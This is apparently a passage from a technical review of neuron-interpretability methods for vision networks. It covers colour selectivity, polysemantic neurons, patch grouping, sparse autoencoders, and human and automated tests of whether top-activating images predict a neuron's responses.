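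With both approaches, researchers also found many neurons tuned to hues between orange and blue or cyan. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found a broad spread of hues in the early layers that narrowed towards a blue–orange axis in the late ones. Their result is better evidence that the networks themselves prefer these colours, since they changed the colours and measured the responses. The preference probably comes from the training photographs, but all three networks were trained on ImageNet, so this experiment can't confirm it. A direct test would be to rotate every hue in the training photographs by the same angle, train a new network, and see whether its preferred hues rotate too.

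Studies using different methods have reached different conclusions about how colour sensitivity changes with depth. Rafegas and colleagues found a smaller share of colour-selective neurons in deeper layers, and Engilberge and colleagues found that average colour sensitivity fell. In all three networks that Flachot and Gegenfurtner studied, however, colour sensitivity was high in the last convolutional layer. Both of the methods that showed a decline may underestimate the colour sensitivity of deep neurons, so the decline is less certain than the agreement between the two earlier studies suggests. Deep neurons respond to fewer images, which lowers an average over all images, and their top patches vary more, which mixes the colours in a neuron feature.

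If a neuron responds almost equally to red mushrooms and green apples, and a mushroom happens to rank first, a test on the top patch alone will cover only variations on the mushroom. The top patch also ranks first partly because its exact colours activate the neuron strongly, so most changes are likely to lower the activation. Starting from the patch at rank 50 would leave more room for a new colour to raise it.

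Changing one segment at a time can also miss responses that depend on a combination of colours. Suppose a neuron responds whenever an object and its background have different colours. If the background is green, recolouring only the object would make the neuron seem to respond to every hue except green. The researcher would have to change both segments together to discover that the response depends on contrast. With three segments and 12 hues, changing one segment at a time takes 36 images, but testing every combination takes 1,728.

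Using more patches also takes more computation. Testing the top patch of each of VGG-M's 1,888 convolutional neurons would take about 68,000 images at 36 images per patch, and testing 100 patches per neuron would take about 6.8 million. The greyscale test needs only one extra image per patch, or 188,800 for 100 patches per neuron. A reasonable compromise would be to run the greyscale test on every neuron, then recolour perhaps 10 varied top patches for each neuron with a high score.

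### A shortcut for colour information

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues used the greyscale colour index to assess the effect of adding a long skip connection, which carries the output of a network's first block of layers straight to its last block. The idea came from a nerve pathway that links an early relay station for vision directly to V4, an area of the cortex that processes shape and colour. They expected the connection to give the last block colour information that the layers in between had not transformed.

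Accuracy improved for every network and image collection:

| Image collection | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 64% → 74% | 68% → 75% | 66% → 70% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 varied classes) | 20% → 23% | 28% → 29% | 24% → 27% |
| Birds (315 species) | 47% → 62% | 60% → 77% | 65% → 74% |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 25% → 43% | 48% → 57% | 45% → 57% |

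Each figure comes from the best of five training runs, so a gain of one point means little. The gains were largest for birds and flowers, which often differ in colour. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because fine textures from the first block could also help tell birds apart.

To test the role of colour, Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues divided the filters in the last block into four bands by their greyscale colour index and removed one band at a time. In several cases, removing the filters with an index above 0.75 harmed the networks with the new connection much more than those without it. The extra loss was 9 percentage points for VGG16 on flowers and 10 for ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet.

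Networks with the connection had more filters with a low colour-selectivity index, but the filters with a high index contributed more to accuracy than before. Removing filters with a low index also sometimes did more damage than before, so Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues conclude that the connection probably also helps with weak colours and grey textures. Training both designs on grey photographs would separate the two effects, because any gain that remained could not come from colour.

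### Colour selectivity in DINOv2

Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, extended the greyscale test to DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. The networks summarise each image as a list of numbers, and Bianco treated each number as the output of one neuron.

Bianco's index is the ratio of grey to colour responses. Unlike the greyscale colour index, it doesn't subtract this ratio from 1, so a low value means high selectivity. Bianco called a neuron colour selective if the ratio was below 0.25, which corresponds to a greyscale colour index above 0.75. By this strict standard, about 10% of DINOv2's neurons were colour selective, compared with about 26% in vision transformers trained with labels or hashtags and 1.4% in ResNet-18, a CNN.

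These percentages are not comparable with the 32% for VGG-M, because Bianco used handwritten digits in ten colours instead of photographs. For each neuron, he took the 1,000 coloured digits with the highest activations and compared them with the original white digits. A neuron that responds strongly only to red mushrooms may hardly respond to a red 7. The white digits are also brighter than the coloured ones, so the comparison changes brightness as well as colour.

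Negative outputs cause another problem. A transformer neuron's outputs can add up to a negative total for the colour images and a positive total for the grey versions. Bianco sets the ratio to infinity in this case, so the neuron counts as not colour selective even though removing the colour reversed the sign of its total response.

Bianco linked the larger share of colour-selective neurons in the transformers trained with labels to their better performance on tasks such as naming the colour of a car. But a larger share did not always go with better performance. The four DINOv2 networks had a much larger share than ResNet-18, yet on one set of vehicle photographs with 15 colours, simple classifiers using their outputs were right 45.4% of the time on average, compared with 54.6% for ResNet-18.

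Bianco then used the index to adjust DINOv2's outputs without retraining it. He took the square root of the size of each non-selective neuron's output, kept its sign, and left the other neurons unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 45.4% to 58.6% on the 15 vehicle colours and from 38.1% to 53.8% on skin colours in cartoon faces. The change brought no overall gain in finding shadows or skin in photographs.

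The adjustment takes the square root of the non-selective neurons' outputs and does not make the colour-selective neurons stronger. The outputs lie between −1 and 1, so taking the square root makes them larger, with 0.01 becoming 0.1 and 0.04 becoming 0.2. It also reduces the ratio between them, in this example from 4 to 2. Bianco's search over possible adjustments included taking the square root of every output, which gave lower accuracy on the coloured digits. This suggests that the choice of neurons mattered, but a stronger test would apply the same adjustment to an equal number of neurons picked at random.

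## Other preferred patterns and weaker responses that the average leaves out

Averaging the 100 patches that most activate a neuron can hide part of what it responds to. If the neuron has several preferred patterns, the average blends them into one picture. Sorting the patches into groups by pattern and averaging each group separately can prevent much of this blending. If the neuron also responds to other things more weakly, the average leaves them out, because they only appear in patches ranked below the top 100.

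### Neurons with several preferred patterns

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated patterns. An early example is the unit Girshick and colleagues found that responded to dog faces and arrays of dots. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) shows more examples in ResNets, a later family of CNNs, including a neuron whose top images contain lipsticks and wild boars. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents each concept with a combination of neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several concepts.

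A neuron can also respond to different forms of one thing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call such neurons multifaceted in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Their example is an output neuron for grocery stores, which has to respond to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. It isn't always clear whether a neuron responds to several things or to several forms of one thing. One of their neurons had turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks among its top 15 images, which could count as four patterns or as one ("something underwater"). The average is blurred either way, because a turtle and a diver don't line up.

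The usual remedy is to sort the patches into groups and average each group separately. Researchers sort them by comparing the activations that the patches produce inside a network, because in raw pixels a dog facing left may differ from a dog facing right as much as from a keyboard.

Splitting the patches into groups puts fewer in each average, so more accidental detail survives. If the patches are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the details they don't share to about 10% of their original strength. With two groups of 50, the figure is 14% in each average, and with ten groups of 10, it is 32%.

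### Averaging within groups

Nguyen and colleagues used a close variant of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. They applied the following procedure to an output neuron, such as the one for bell peppers.

1. Run all the training photographs of bell peppers (about 1,300) through the network, and record the 4,096 activations in the layer just before the output.
2. Reduce the 4,096 numbers for each photograph to 50 with principal component analysis.
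3. Arrange the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts photographs with similar numbers close together.
4. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means clustering.
5. In each group, average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre.
6. Use this average, instead of random noise, as the starting image for a synthetic visualization.

The ten results for bell peppers include yellow peppers, green peppers still on the plant, a single red pepper on a white background, and a group of red peppers. Averaging all the photographs would have mixed these colours.

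For neurons inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues started from the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000, that most activated the neuron. They compared these using the activations of the neuron's own layer, which for a patch in the third layer meant the 384 activations at the patch's position. Keeping one image in 50 is a much looser selection than the one for a neuron feature, but they also tried between 25 and 150 images and saw no improvement.

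In the first two layers, the pictures for different groups looked much the same. From the third layer on they differed, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number and kind of objects in higher layers. Nguyen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the trend fits the blurred neuron features that Rafegas and colleagues found in deeper layers of VGG-M.

Stopping after step 5 effectively gives one unweighted neuron feature for each group. Step 6 sharpens these blurry averages but can also change their content. When Nguyen and colleagues started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, the optimisation produced whole ones. In one fully connected layer, a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The synthetic picture is therefore a poor record of what was in the group, so it makes sense to show the group's average or its photographs beside it.

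Another weakness is that Nguyen and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, and they describe finding the true number as an open question. K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if all the photographs are alike. For output neurons, the groups also depend on the label rather than on the activations, so a group of stuffed peppers would appear on the map even if stuffed peppers hardly activated the neuron.

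### Grouping by the route through the network

Two photographs can activate the same neuron by way of different earlier neurons. Dreyer and colleagues use this to sort a neuron's top images. For each image, they calculate how much every neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron *k*:

contribution of *i* = *A*ᵢ × ∂*A*ₖ / ∂*A*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ is the activation of the earlier neuron, and the derivative measures how sensitive *A*ₖ is to *A*ᵢ. An earlier neuron contributes nothing if it is inactive or if *A*ₖ is not sensitive to its activation.

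Suppose that neuron *k* adds up the activations of a fur neuron and a wall neuron, and ignores a sky neuron:

| Photograph | Fur | Walls | Sky | Activation of *k* | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 8 | 0 | 12 | 8 | (8, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | (8, 0, 0) |
| Maze outdoors | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 | (0, 8, 0) |

The outdoor dog's raw activations are closer to the maze's (a distance of 11.3) than to the indoor dog's (12), because the outdoor dog and maze photographs both contain sky. The two dogs have identical contributions, which are 11.3 away from the maze's.

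Dreyer and colleagues tried this on three ResNets trained on ImageNet. They took the top 100 images for each neuron in the next-to-last layer and split them into two groups with k-means. To check the split, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers. In a good split, the distances between these lists are small within each group and large between groups.

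Their method separated the images better than an earlier one that groups them by raw activations, and almost as well as sorting the crops themselves with DINOv2. The same was true with three, four or five groups. Raw activations were misleading for one neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, because its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, which changed the activations but were irrelevant to this neuron.

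Once the groups exist, researchers can assign a new image to the group whose contributions most resemble its own. This identifies which of the neuron's patterns caused a particular activation, which an average cannot do. The method needs an extra backward calculation for every image, and the researcher must choose the number of groups. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the result only with CLIP and list tests with people as future work.

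Grouping patches by contributions does not align them, so a group that contained only dogs would still give a blurred average if the dogs faced different ways.

### Shared details that don't line up

*Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) avoids the alignment problem by comparing a network's features for each image instead of the pixels. The study examines why some cells in the macaque brain that respond mostly to bodies also respond to certain objects.

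They recorded the activity of small clusters of cells while monkeys looked at 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in various poses. For each recording site, they trained a model that predicts the response as a weighted sum of features from a ResNet:

predicted response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Here *a* is the strength of a feature in the image and *w* is its importance to the cells. Given an object that strongly activates the cells, the program looks for the body image with the most similar weighted features. It then gives each feature a score:

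score = (*w* × strength in the body image) × (*w* × strength in the object image) / (length of the body's weighted list × length of the object's weighted list)

Suppose that there are three equally important features (a long thin part, a round part and fur), with strengths of (4, 0, 3) in the body and (4, 3, 0) in the object. Both vectors have a length of 5, so multiplying the matching strengths and dividing by 25 gives scores of (0.64, 0, 0). Only the long thin part has a score above zero, because it is the only feature present in both. The program finds the pixels that affect each feature in each image separately, and highlights them in proportion to the feature's score. It can therefore highlight both an arm at the left of one image and a handle at the right of the other, whereas an average of the images would show both as faint and blurred.

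The scores add up to the similarity between the two images, and the total strength of the highlighting can't exceed this sum, so a pair with little in common produces only faint highlights. Some strongly activating objects had no good match among the bodies, and the pictures for these pairs were faint.

Although the models had learned only from bodies, their predictions for objects correlated significantly and positively with the recorded responses at about 94% of the sites in one brain region and 95% in the other. Many of the highlighted object parts resembled limbs, tails, heads or torsos. Lappe and colleagues chose the examples from sites where the model predicted responses to objects reasonably well, so the examples don't show how often the method gives a clear answer.

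When applied to nerve cells, the method depends on the quality of the model. This problem largely disappears for a neuron in a CNN, because the network supplies the exact calculation. But the method explains only two images at a time, and a set of 100 top patches contains 4,950 pairs. It would work best if the patches were grouped first and one or two pairs were taken from each group.

### Scoring how similar a neuron's images are

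Nobody can inspect every neuron's patches for mixtures, so a number for identifying which neurons to check is useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for monosemanticity, the opposite of polysemanticity. It measures how much the images that activate a neuron resemble one another.

The score compares every pair of images, using numerical summaries from DINOv2. It weights each pair by the product of the two activations, after rescaling them so that the neuron's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. Suppose that a neuron has activations of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots and 0.1 for a photograph of a ruler:

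| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Similarity × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot and parrot | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| First parrot and ruler | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Second parrot and ruler | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The weighted average is 0.738 / 0.98, or about 0.75. Pach and colleagues describe their score as a weighted average, but the formula they print divides by the number of pairs, which would give 0.25 here. With that divisor, a neuron that is inactive for most images could never score close to 1. Their results include scores of 1.00, so they presumably divided by the sum of the weights. (The published formula for the neuron feature has a similar problem with its divisor.)

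When people compared the top 16 images for each of two neurons and chose the more uniform set, the majority picked the neuron with the higher score 79% of the time.

Pach and colleagues used the score to evaluate sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. Each position in the list acts as a new neuron. This is meant to separate the patterns of a mixed neuron into different positions. Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer, allowing about 20 of the new neurons to be active per image.

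In every layer tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best unit in an autoencoder of the same size scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. In autoencoders 64 times as large, the best units scored 1.00. With that many more units, the best one would probably score higher anyway, so the comparison at equal size is more informative. At equal size, about 90% of the autoencoder units in the last layer scored better than the original neurons.

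The rescaling makes even this comparison less fair. CLIP's original neurons have both negative and positive outputs, so an image with an ordinary output near zero can get a rescaled activation of around 0.5. There are so many of these images that they dominate the score, whatever the top images look like. The autoencoder's units are zero for most images, so those images have no weight in the score. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects how often a unit is active rather than how many patterns it mixes. Scoring only the top 100 images for each neuron or unit would be a more direct test.

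There is better evidence that individual units affect the output. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a system that combines CLIP with a language model, and asked it for a love poem. As they raised the value of a unit for pencils, the poem became one about pencils.

An autoencoder describes an approximation of the network. With 20 active units per image, the reconstruction captured 66.8% of the variance in the original activations. Allowing only one active unit gave more uniform images but captured just 31.3%. Neuron features made from an autoencoder's units could therefore be clear and still leave out a third of what the layer encodes.

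The score would be easy to use with neuron features, since relative activations can serve as the weights. However, it doesn't always reveal whether the patches form distinct groups. Suppose a neuron's 100 top patches form two groups of 50, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them. With equal weights, the score is 0.45. A neuron whose patches all have a similarity of 0.45 to one another gets the same score, although grouping would help only the first neuron. Comparing the distances within and between groups, as Dreyer and colleagues do, distinguishes the two neurons.

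### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

All these methods can sort the top patches, but they can't show how the neuron responds to patches further down the ranking. Gale, Martin and colleagues measured how misleading the top of the ranking can be in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first two fully connected layers for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

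Gale and colleagues compared several scores for class selectivity. The simplest, precision, is the share of a unit's top 60 images that come from its most common class. They adapted it from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, who had concluded that object detectors emerge in a CNN trained to recognise scenes, and who required a score above 0.75 for a unit to count as one. In the original version, people judged what the important part of each image showed, whereas Gale and colleagues used the class labels.

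One unit in the first fully connected layer looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the top 60 images that are monarchs | 59 of 60 (98%) |
| Share of all monarchs that are in the top 60 | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| Share of all monarchs with an activation of zero | 72 of 1,241 (6%) |

The other monarchs' activations were spread across the whole range in between. The study used only photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, so the network must have recognised those 72 butterflies without any contribution from this unit.

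Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises the share of monarchs above it minus the share of other images above it. For this unit, the largest difference was 0.82. Monarchs make up only about one in 580 of the photographs, so a threshold with this difference can still let in far more other images than monarchs. For example, one that admitted 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other images would let through about 1,100 monarchs and 57,600 other images. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the best threshold were not monarchs. This is slightly more than their other figures seem to allow, but either way the great majority were not monarchs.

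Averages over all images can mislead too. The class selectivity score that Morcos and colleagues used in their ablation experiments compares the mean activation for one class with the mean for all the others:

selectivity = (class mean − mean of the others) / (class mean + mean of the others)

The monarch unit scored 0.92. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. For example, if a unit has an activation of 10 for every monarch and for 5% of the other images, and zero for the rest, the means are 10 and 0.5 and the score is 0.90, even though about 36,000 other images activate the unit as strongly as a monarch does.

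The strictest test measures the share of a class's images that rank above every image from any other class. The best result for any unit was 8%, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends partly on what "detector" means. They interpret the monarch unit as responding to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. A neuron feature might well show that feature accurately, but it would be a mistake to label the picture "monarch butterfly" and assume that the neuron detects monarchs.

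The class selectivity index of Rafegas and colleagues has the same weakness as precision, because it counts the classes among the top patches only. With 98 monarchs and two patches from other classes, it would be (100 − 3) / 99, or 0.98. Two imaginary neurons show how much such a score leaves open:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 patches from one class | 100 | 100 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 |
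| Images of that class above half the highest activation | 1,200 of 1,300 | 150 of 1,300 |
| Images of other classes above half the highest activation | 300 | 6,000 |

Of the images that activate neuron A at least half as strongly as its maximum, 80% belong to the class, compared with about 2% for neuron B. The high scores that Rafegas and colleagues found in the fifth layer therefore describe only the strongest responses, and the layer may contain neurons of both kinds. Reporting the last two rows of this table beside the index would show which kind each neuron is.

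### Patterns that lower the response

Recordings from the visual cortex of macaques have shown that the images at the bottom of a neuron's ranking can be as informative as those at the top. Neuroscientists recorded from cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in V4 while monkeys viewed thousands of photographs. They trained a CNN-based model for each cell, kept the models that predicted new responses well, and used them to rank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs from weakest to strongest predicted response.

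Some cells were nearly silent for all but a few images. Others were active even when the screen was grey, and photographs raised or lowered their activity from that level. For these cells, the lowest-ranked images resembled one another about as closely as the highest-ranked ones did. A cell in V4 might respond to one kind of curve or texture and fall below its resting level for another, with no obvious relationship between the two that would have let anyone predict the second from the first.

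Much of this evidence comes from the models' predictions. The researchers checked these predictions against recorded responses to 75 photographs. For cells with a high resting level of activity, the image with the lowest predicted response usually pushed the cell below that level. The check failed for the nearly silent cells because they had hardly any activity to suppress.

A CNN neuron resembles the nearly silent cells, since the network sets all negative results to zero. But a program can simply read the sum before this step, keep a second list of the 100 patches with the lowest sums, and average those too. In the first layer this adds little, because the patch with the lowest sum is roughly the negative of the one with the highest. In deeper layers, the second average could show an inhibiting pattern that the neuron feature doesn't show. This second average would have the same faults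 as any average, and its patches need the same checks.

### Different collections, different patterns

The top of the ranking also depends on which images are available. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of dependence with sentences instead of images in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences from four collections by the activation of single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

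In a collection of questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In the printed examples from a collection of novels, characters take something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each list alone would have suggested a clear and simple role for the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. The study covered only 25 neurons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

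They also ranked sentences by random mixtures of neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets. They attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different group of sentences lies at the far end in each. If CNNs behaved the same way, a set of similar top patches would be weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. The problem is probably less severe in CNNs, because Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single neurons there more interpretable than random mixtures. Computing neuron features for random mixtures could test this.

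*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity instead. On this view, the neuron really does respond to all three patterns, and each collection happens to bring out one of them. The two explanations lead to the same advice. A collection that lacks a neuron's strongest pattern will promote a weaker one to the top, so changing the collection is also a way to see weaker responses. (The same work notes that researchers can alter a network so that it fools interpretability methods, which is a reason for extra care with a network from an unknown source.)

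Pooling several collections gives some protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used text from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and found that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. A program that computes neuron features could also record the origin of each patch with almost no extra work. But if one collection supplies every top patch, the pooled list still doesn't show how the neuron responds to the others.

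### Checks to make before trusting the picture

The most useful check is to print some of the patches beside the average. Sixteen are enough to reveal most mixtures if they are drawn from the whole ranked list (for example, every sixth patch), because the first few are often the most alike.

A second picture can show how much the patches vary at each pixel:

spread = √( Σ *w*ⱼ(*I*ⱼ − NF)² / Σ *w*ⱼ )

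Here NF is the weighted sum of the patches divided by the sum of the weights. For the mixture of red and green patches that averages to dark yellow, the spread is about 128 in the red and green channels, whereas it would be zero if every patch were the same dark yellow. The spread also shows edges that cancel in the average. Patches of (200, 50) and (50, 200) average to a plain grey, but the spread is 75 at both pixels.

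A large spread can come from a mixture of patterns, one pattern in many positions, or a varying background, and the spread alone doesn't show which. Comparing it with the spread of 100 random patches shows which parts of the picture are more consistent than chance. If few parts are, the next step is to group the patches. Two patterns should form separate groups, while a single pattern that shifts gradually from patch to patch should not.

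A program can sample a neuron's weaker responses by dividing the neuron's range into ten bands, from 0–10% of the highest activation to 90–100%, and saving ten random patches from each. This requires a second run through the images, but the program saves at most 100 patches per neuron, which is no more than the list of top patches holds.

The program should also count the images in each band. If 100 images have an average relative activation of 0.85 and another 40,000 average 0.45, the weaker group produces about 200 times as much activation in total. That group could matter far more to the layers that follow, but the neuron feature doesn't include it.

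As a last check, the researcher runs the same network on a second collection with different subjects and recomputes the neuron feature. For instance, a network trained on ImageNet's objects could be tested on photographs of places. Activations from both collections should be measured against the first collection's maximum. If the highest activation in the second collection is only 40% of that maximum, even the best patches there are weak responses and fail the usual 70% threshold. Measuring them against the second collection's own maximum would make them seem strong.

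## Experiments on whether people can predict a neuron from its top patches

Printing patches beside a neuron feature is useful only if people can learn from them what the neuron responds to. They can to some extent, but recent evidence suggests the usual test overstates how much. In that test, people see images that strongly activate a neuron and others that don't, then choose which of two new images activates it more. In the largest study they were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which carry little or no information about its preferred pattern. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, when accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

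### The forced-choice task

Each trial covers one neuron. Nine reference images with very high activations appear on one side of the screen, and nine with very low activations appear on the other. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between them, one from each end of the neuron's activation ranking. The participant picks the query image that belongs with the high-activation images and rates their confidence. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks.

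An accuracy of 80% overstates how often people know the answer, because half of their guesses will be right. A person who knows the answer in 60% of trials and guesses in the other 40% will score 60% + 20% = 80%. By the same reasoning, an accuracy of 92% means knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and 67% means knowing it in only 34%.

The reference images are whole photographs, not patches. The researchers rank the photographs by the neuron's mean activation over its map, while a neuron feature depends on the highest single activation. The two rankings can differ a lot. On a 13 by 13 map, an activation of 2 everywhere gives a mean of 2, but a single activation of 50 with zeros elsewhere gives a mean of about 0.3. The first photograph would rank above the second in these experiments, but below it for a neuron feature.

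### Nine images, one image or none

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task to find out whether synthetic visualizations help people. They used Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a CNN trained on ImageNet, and included photographs as a simple baseline. The photographs turned out to be more helpful:

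| Reference images | Participants | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine high, nine low | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine high, nine low | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One high | 23 | 73% | 64% |

The first group did little better than guessing without reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic visualizations. Both groups were small, and the drop from 82% to 72% for synthetic visualizations shows how much the results can vary between experiments.

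The last row is the most relevant to neuron features, because a neuron feature is also a single picture of what raises the activation. One photograph contains many things, and a person can't tell which of them the neuron responds to. Adding either high-activation or low-activation images tended to help, especially with photographs.

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between people who knew about CNNs and people who didn't. Neurons with especially clear synthetic visualizations were not much easier to predict than randomly chosen ones. The second result is mildly reassuring about hand-picked examples in general, but it may not apply to the neuron features that Rafegas and colleagues selected, because blur is a much bigger problem for averages than for synthetic visualizations.

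Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to understand how a neuron responds to natural images. That seems right, but both query images came from the extremes of the ranking, which makes them the easiest to tell apart.

### Covering part of an image

A person might pass the first test by recognising the photographs' general subject. If all the high-activation images show dogs, for example, the query image with a dog will usually be the right choice, whether the neuron responds to ears, fur or grass. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task in which both query images show the same scene.

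They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron in Inception V1 and made copies, each with a different part covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels in the average colour of the area it covered. They kept the copies with the lowest and highest activation. Participants had to choose the one with the higher activation, so guessing would again give 50%.

Five groups of 50 online participants saw different references, all with high activations:

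| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic visualizations | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic visualizations | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important area | 66–67% |

The four groups with references did significantly better than the group without them, but not significantly better than one another. Even showing people the important area of each photograph made no clear difference.

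Participants scored 60% without references, so people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied pixels. The references added only six or seven percentage points to the participants' 60%. The two researchers who designed the experiment scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

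The test is imperfect because a square can't neatly cover a thin or scattered pattern, and because in some trials the two copies had similar activations, which made the choice hard even for someone who understood the neuron well. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. Still, the result makes it doubtful that scoring 92% in the original task means people know which part of an image activates the neuron.

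### More networks and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the original task to nine networks, from GoogLeNet to recent CNNs and vision transformers. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

People who saw nine high-activation and nine low-activation photographs as references were about 80% accurate for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, even though some had many more weights or had learned from 400 million images. Photographs again helped more than synthetic visualizations in every network where the researchers compared them. Individual neurons within a network differed considerably.

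Zimmermann and colleagues then made the query images less extreme for two of the networks, while keeping the same references. Moving the high-activation query image from the top of the ranking to the 99th percentile sharply reduced accuracy. With synthetic visualizations, people did little better than guessing. An image at the 99th percentile ranks about 12,000th in the ImageNet training set, so it still activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that were easy to predict in the first version were not necessarily easy with the less extreme queries.

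This drop could occur because the less extreme images activate the neuron through a different pattern. To check, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations and found a single smooth peak instead of separate ones. But two patterns with overlapping ranges of activation can easily form one peak, so the plot doesn't rule this out. Whatever the cause, people who have seen only the top images are poor at predicting the neuron's weaker responses. They are unlikely to do better with a neuron feature, which uses at most 100 patches.

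The low-activation references may account for some of the 80%. If all of them show birds against the sky, and one query image does too, a person can choose the other one without any idea of what activates the neuron. The control experiment by Colin and colleagues suggests that this happened. It also changes how two of the networks compare:

| Network | Accuracy with top images | Accuracy with middle-ranked images | Difference |
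|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a CNN) | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

ResNet-50 had the higher score, but the top images helped people more with ViT-B/32. A neuron feature doesn't show what fails to activate the neuron, so these scores probably overstate how much people can learn from high-activation images alone.

### A program in place of the participants

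Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed having a computer take the test instead of people. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel, 2024) presented an automated version, and *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) extended it later that year.

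The program uses DreamSim, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers and has learned from people's judgements of which images look alike. It calculates how similar each query image is, on average, to the high and low references. It then works out:

margin = (*H*₁ − *L*₁) − (*H*₂ − *L*₂)

probability of the right choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / 0.16))

*H*₁ and *L*₁ are the similarities of the high-activation query image to the high and low references, and *H*₂ and *L*₂ are the same similarities for the low-activation query image. If *H*₁ = 0.6, *L*₁ = 0.2, *H*₂ = 0.3 and *L*₂ = 0.4, the margin is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5, and the probability is about 0.96. A neuron's score is the average over 20 such trials.

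The published formula multiplies the margin by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. Since the similarities lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible score would then be about 0.65. Zimmermann and colleagues report scores of 0.99, so they presumably divided.

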